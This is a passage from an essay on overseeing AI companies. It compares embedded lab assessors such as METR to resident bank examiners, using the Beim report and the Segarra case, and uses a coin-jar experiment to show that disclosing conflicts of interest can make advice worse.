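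Using four groups helps most if their work overlaps. Suppose each group has a 30% chance of missing or playing down a serious problem. If two groups examine the problem and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both do so is 9%. If each group studies a different part of the company, the chance stays at 30%, because only one group examines the problem.

Embedded assessors mainly strengthen the critics' fifth step, because they let someone without shares know nearly as much as an insider about particular questions. They can find out whether a model passed a test, whether managers ignored a warning and whether the company followed its own policy. But insiders' stakes don't change, neither company has to follow an assessor's recommendations, and an assessor at Anthropic can't see what the world would be like without Anthropic.

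### What happened to bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison is apt but not entirely reassuring. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One supervisor told Beim he had seen people begin to take the bank's side within three weeks of starting the job.

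The New York Fed hired new examiners in response. One of them, Carmen Segarra, joined in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. They dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her because of her findings, and a court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. Her account is disputed, but Beim had reached similar conclusions about the New York Fed before she arrived.

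The banks didn't pay these examiners, and the examiners had legal authority, but they still came to depend on bank staff for information and companionship. An examiner who wants continued cooperation has a reason to be agreeable. An assessor at an AI lab has the same reason, and has only a contract to rely on if the lab stops cooperating. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them, but it would also have more to lose from a reputation for being difficult.

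Assessors have one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential. When METR publishes a report, other researchers can criticise it for being too soft. Labs and assessors could add other protections, such as moving each assessor to a different lab every year or two. A central fund could pay the assessors and choose where they work, as in the Gujarat trial. These protections would make assessors less dependent on the goodwill of the people they assess, though their duty to the public would still be weaker than a government inspector's.

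### When disclosure makes advice worse

The easiest remedy is to tell people about the conflict and let them allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed how much money was in jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got advice from another participant who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, others if it was high. When the adviser was paid for high guesses, the experimenters sometimes told the guesser so.

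Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed one about $24. The guessers discounted advice they knew was biased, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Guessers earned less and advisers earned more when the conflict was disclosed than when it wasn't.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and they may have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. A lab employee who discloses that she owns shares in the company could feel similarly free to mislead, and her listeners are even less likely to know how much to discount what she says.

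The experiment was a harsh test of disclosure because the advisers were strangers who would never be held accountable for their advice, whereas an AI company's leaders have reputations to protect and critics who check what they say. Most of what the public knows about insiders' stakes also comes from a prospectus and from journalists, and insiders who haven't disclosed their stakes themselves are less likely to feel that disclosure has fulfilled their duty. Knowing the size of the holdings in this industry is useful even if some people use that information badly.

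But disclosure leaves insiders with the same stakes and the same trouble noticing their effects. It works better when it leads to a required action. A federal judge who owns even one share in a party to a case, for example, has to withdraw. A lab could apply a milder version of that rule to its own risk reports by publishing the holdings of everyone who approves a report and requiring at least one signature from someone with no holdings.
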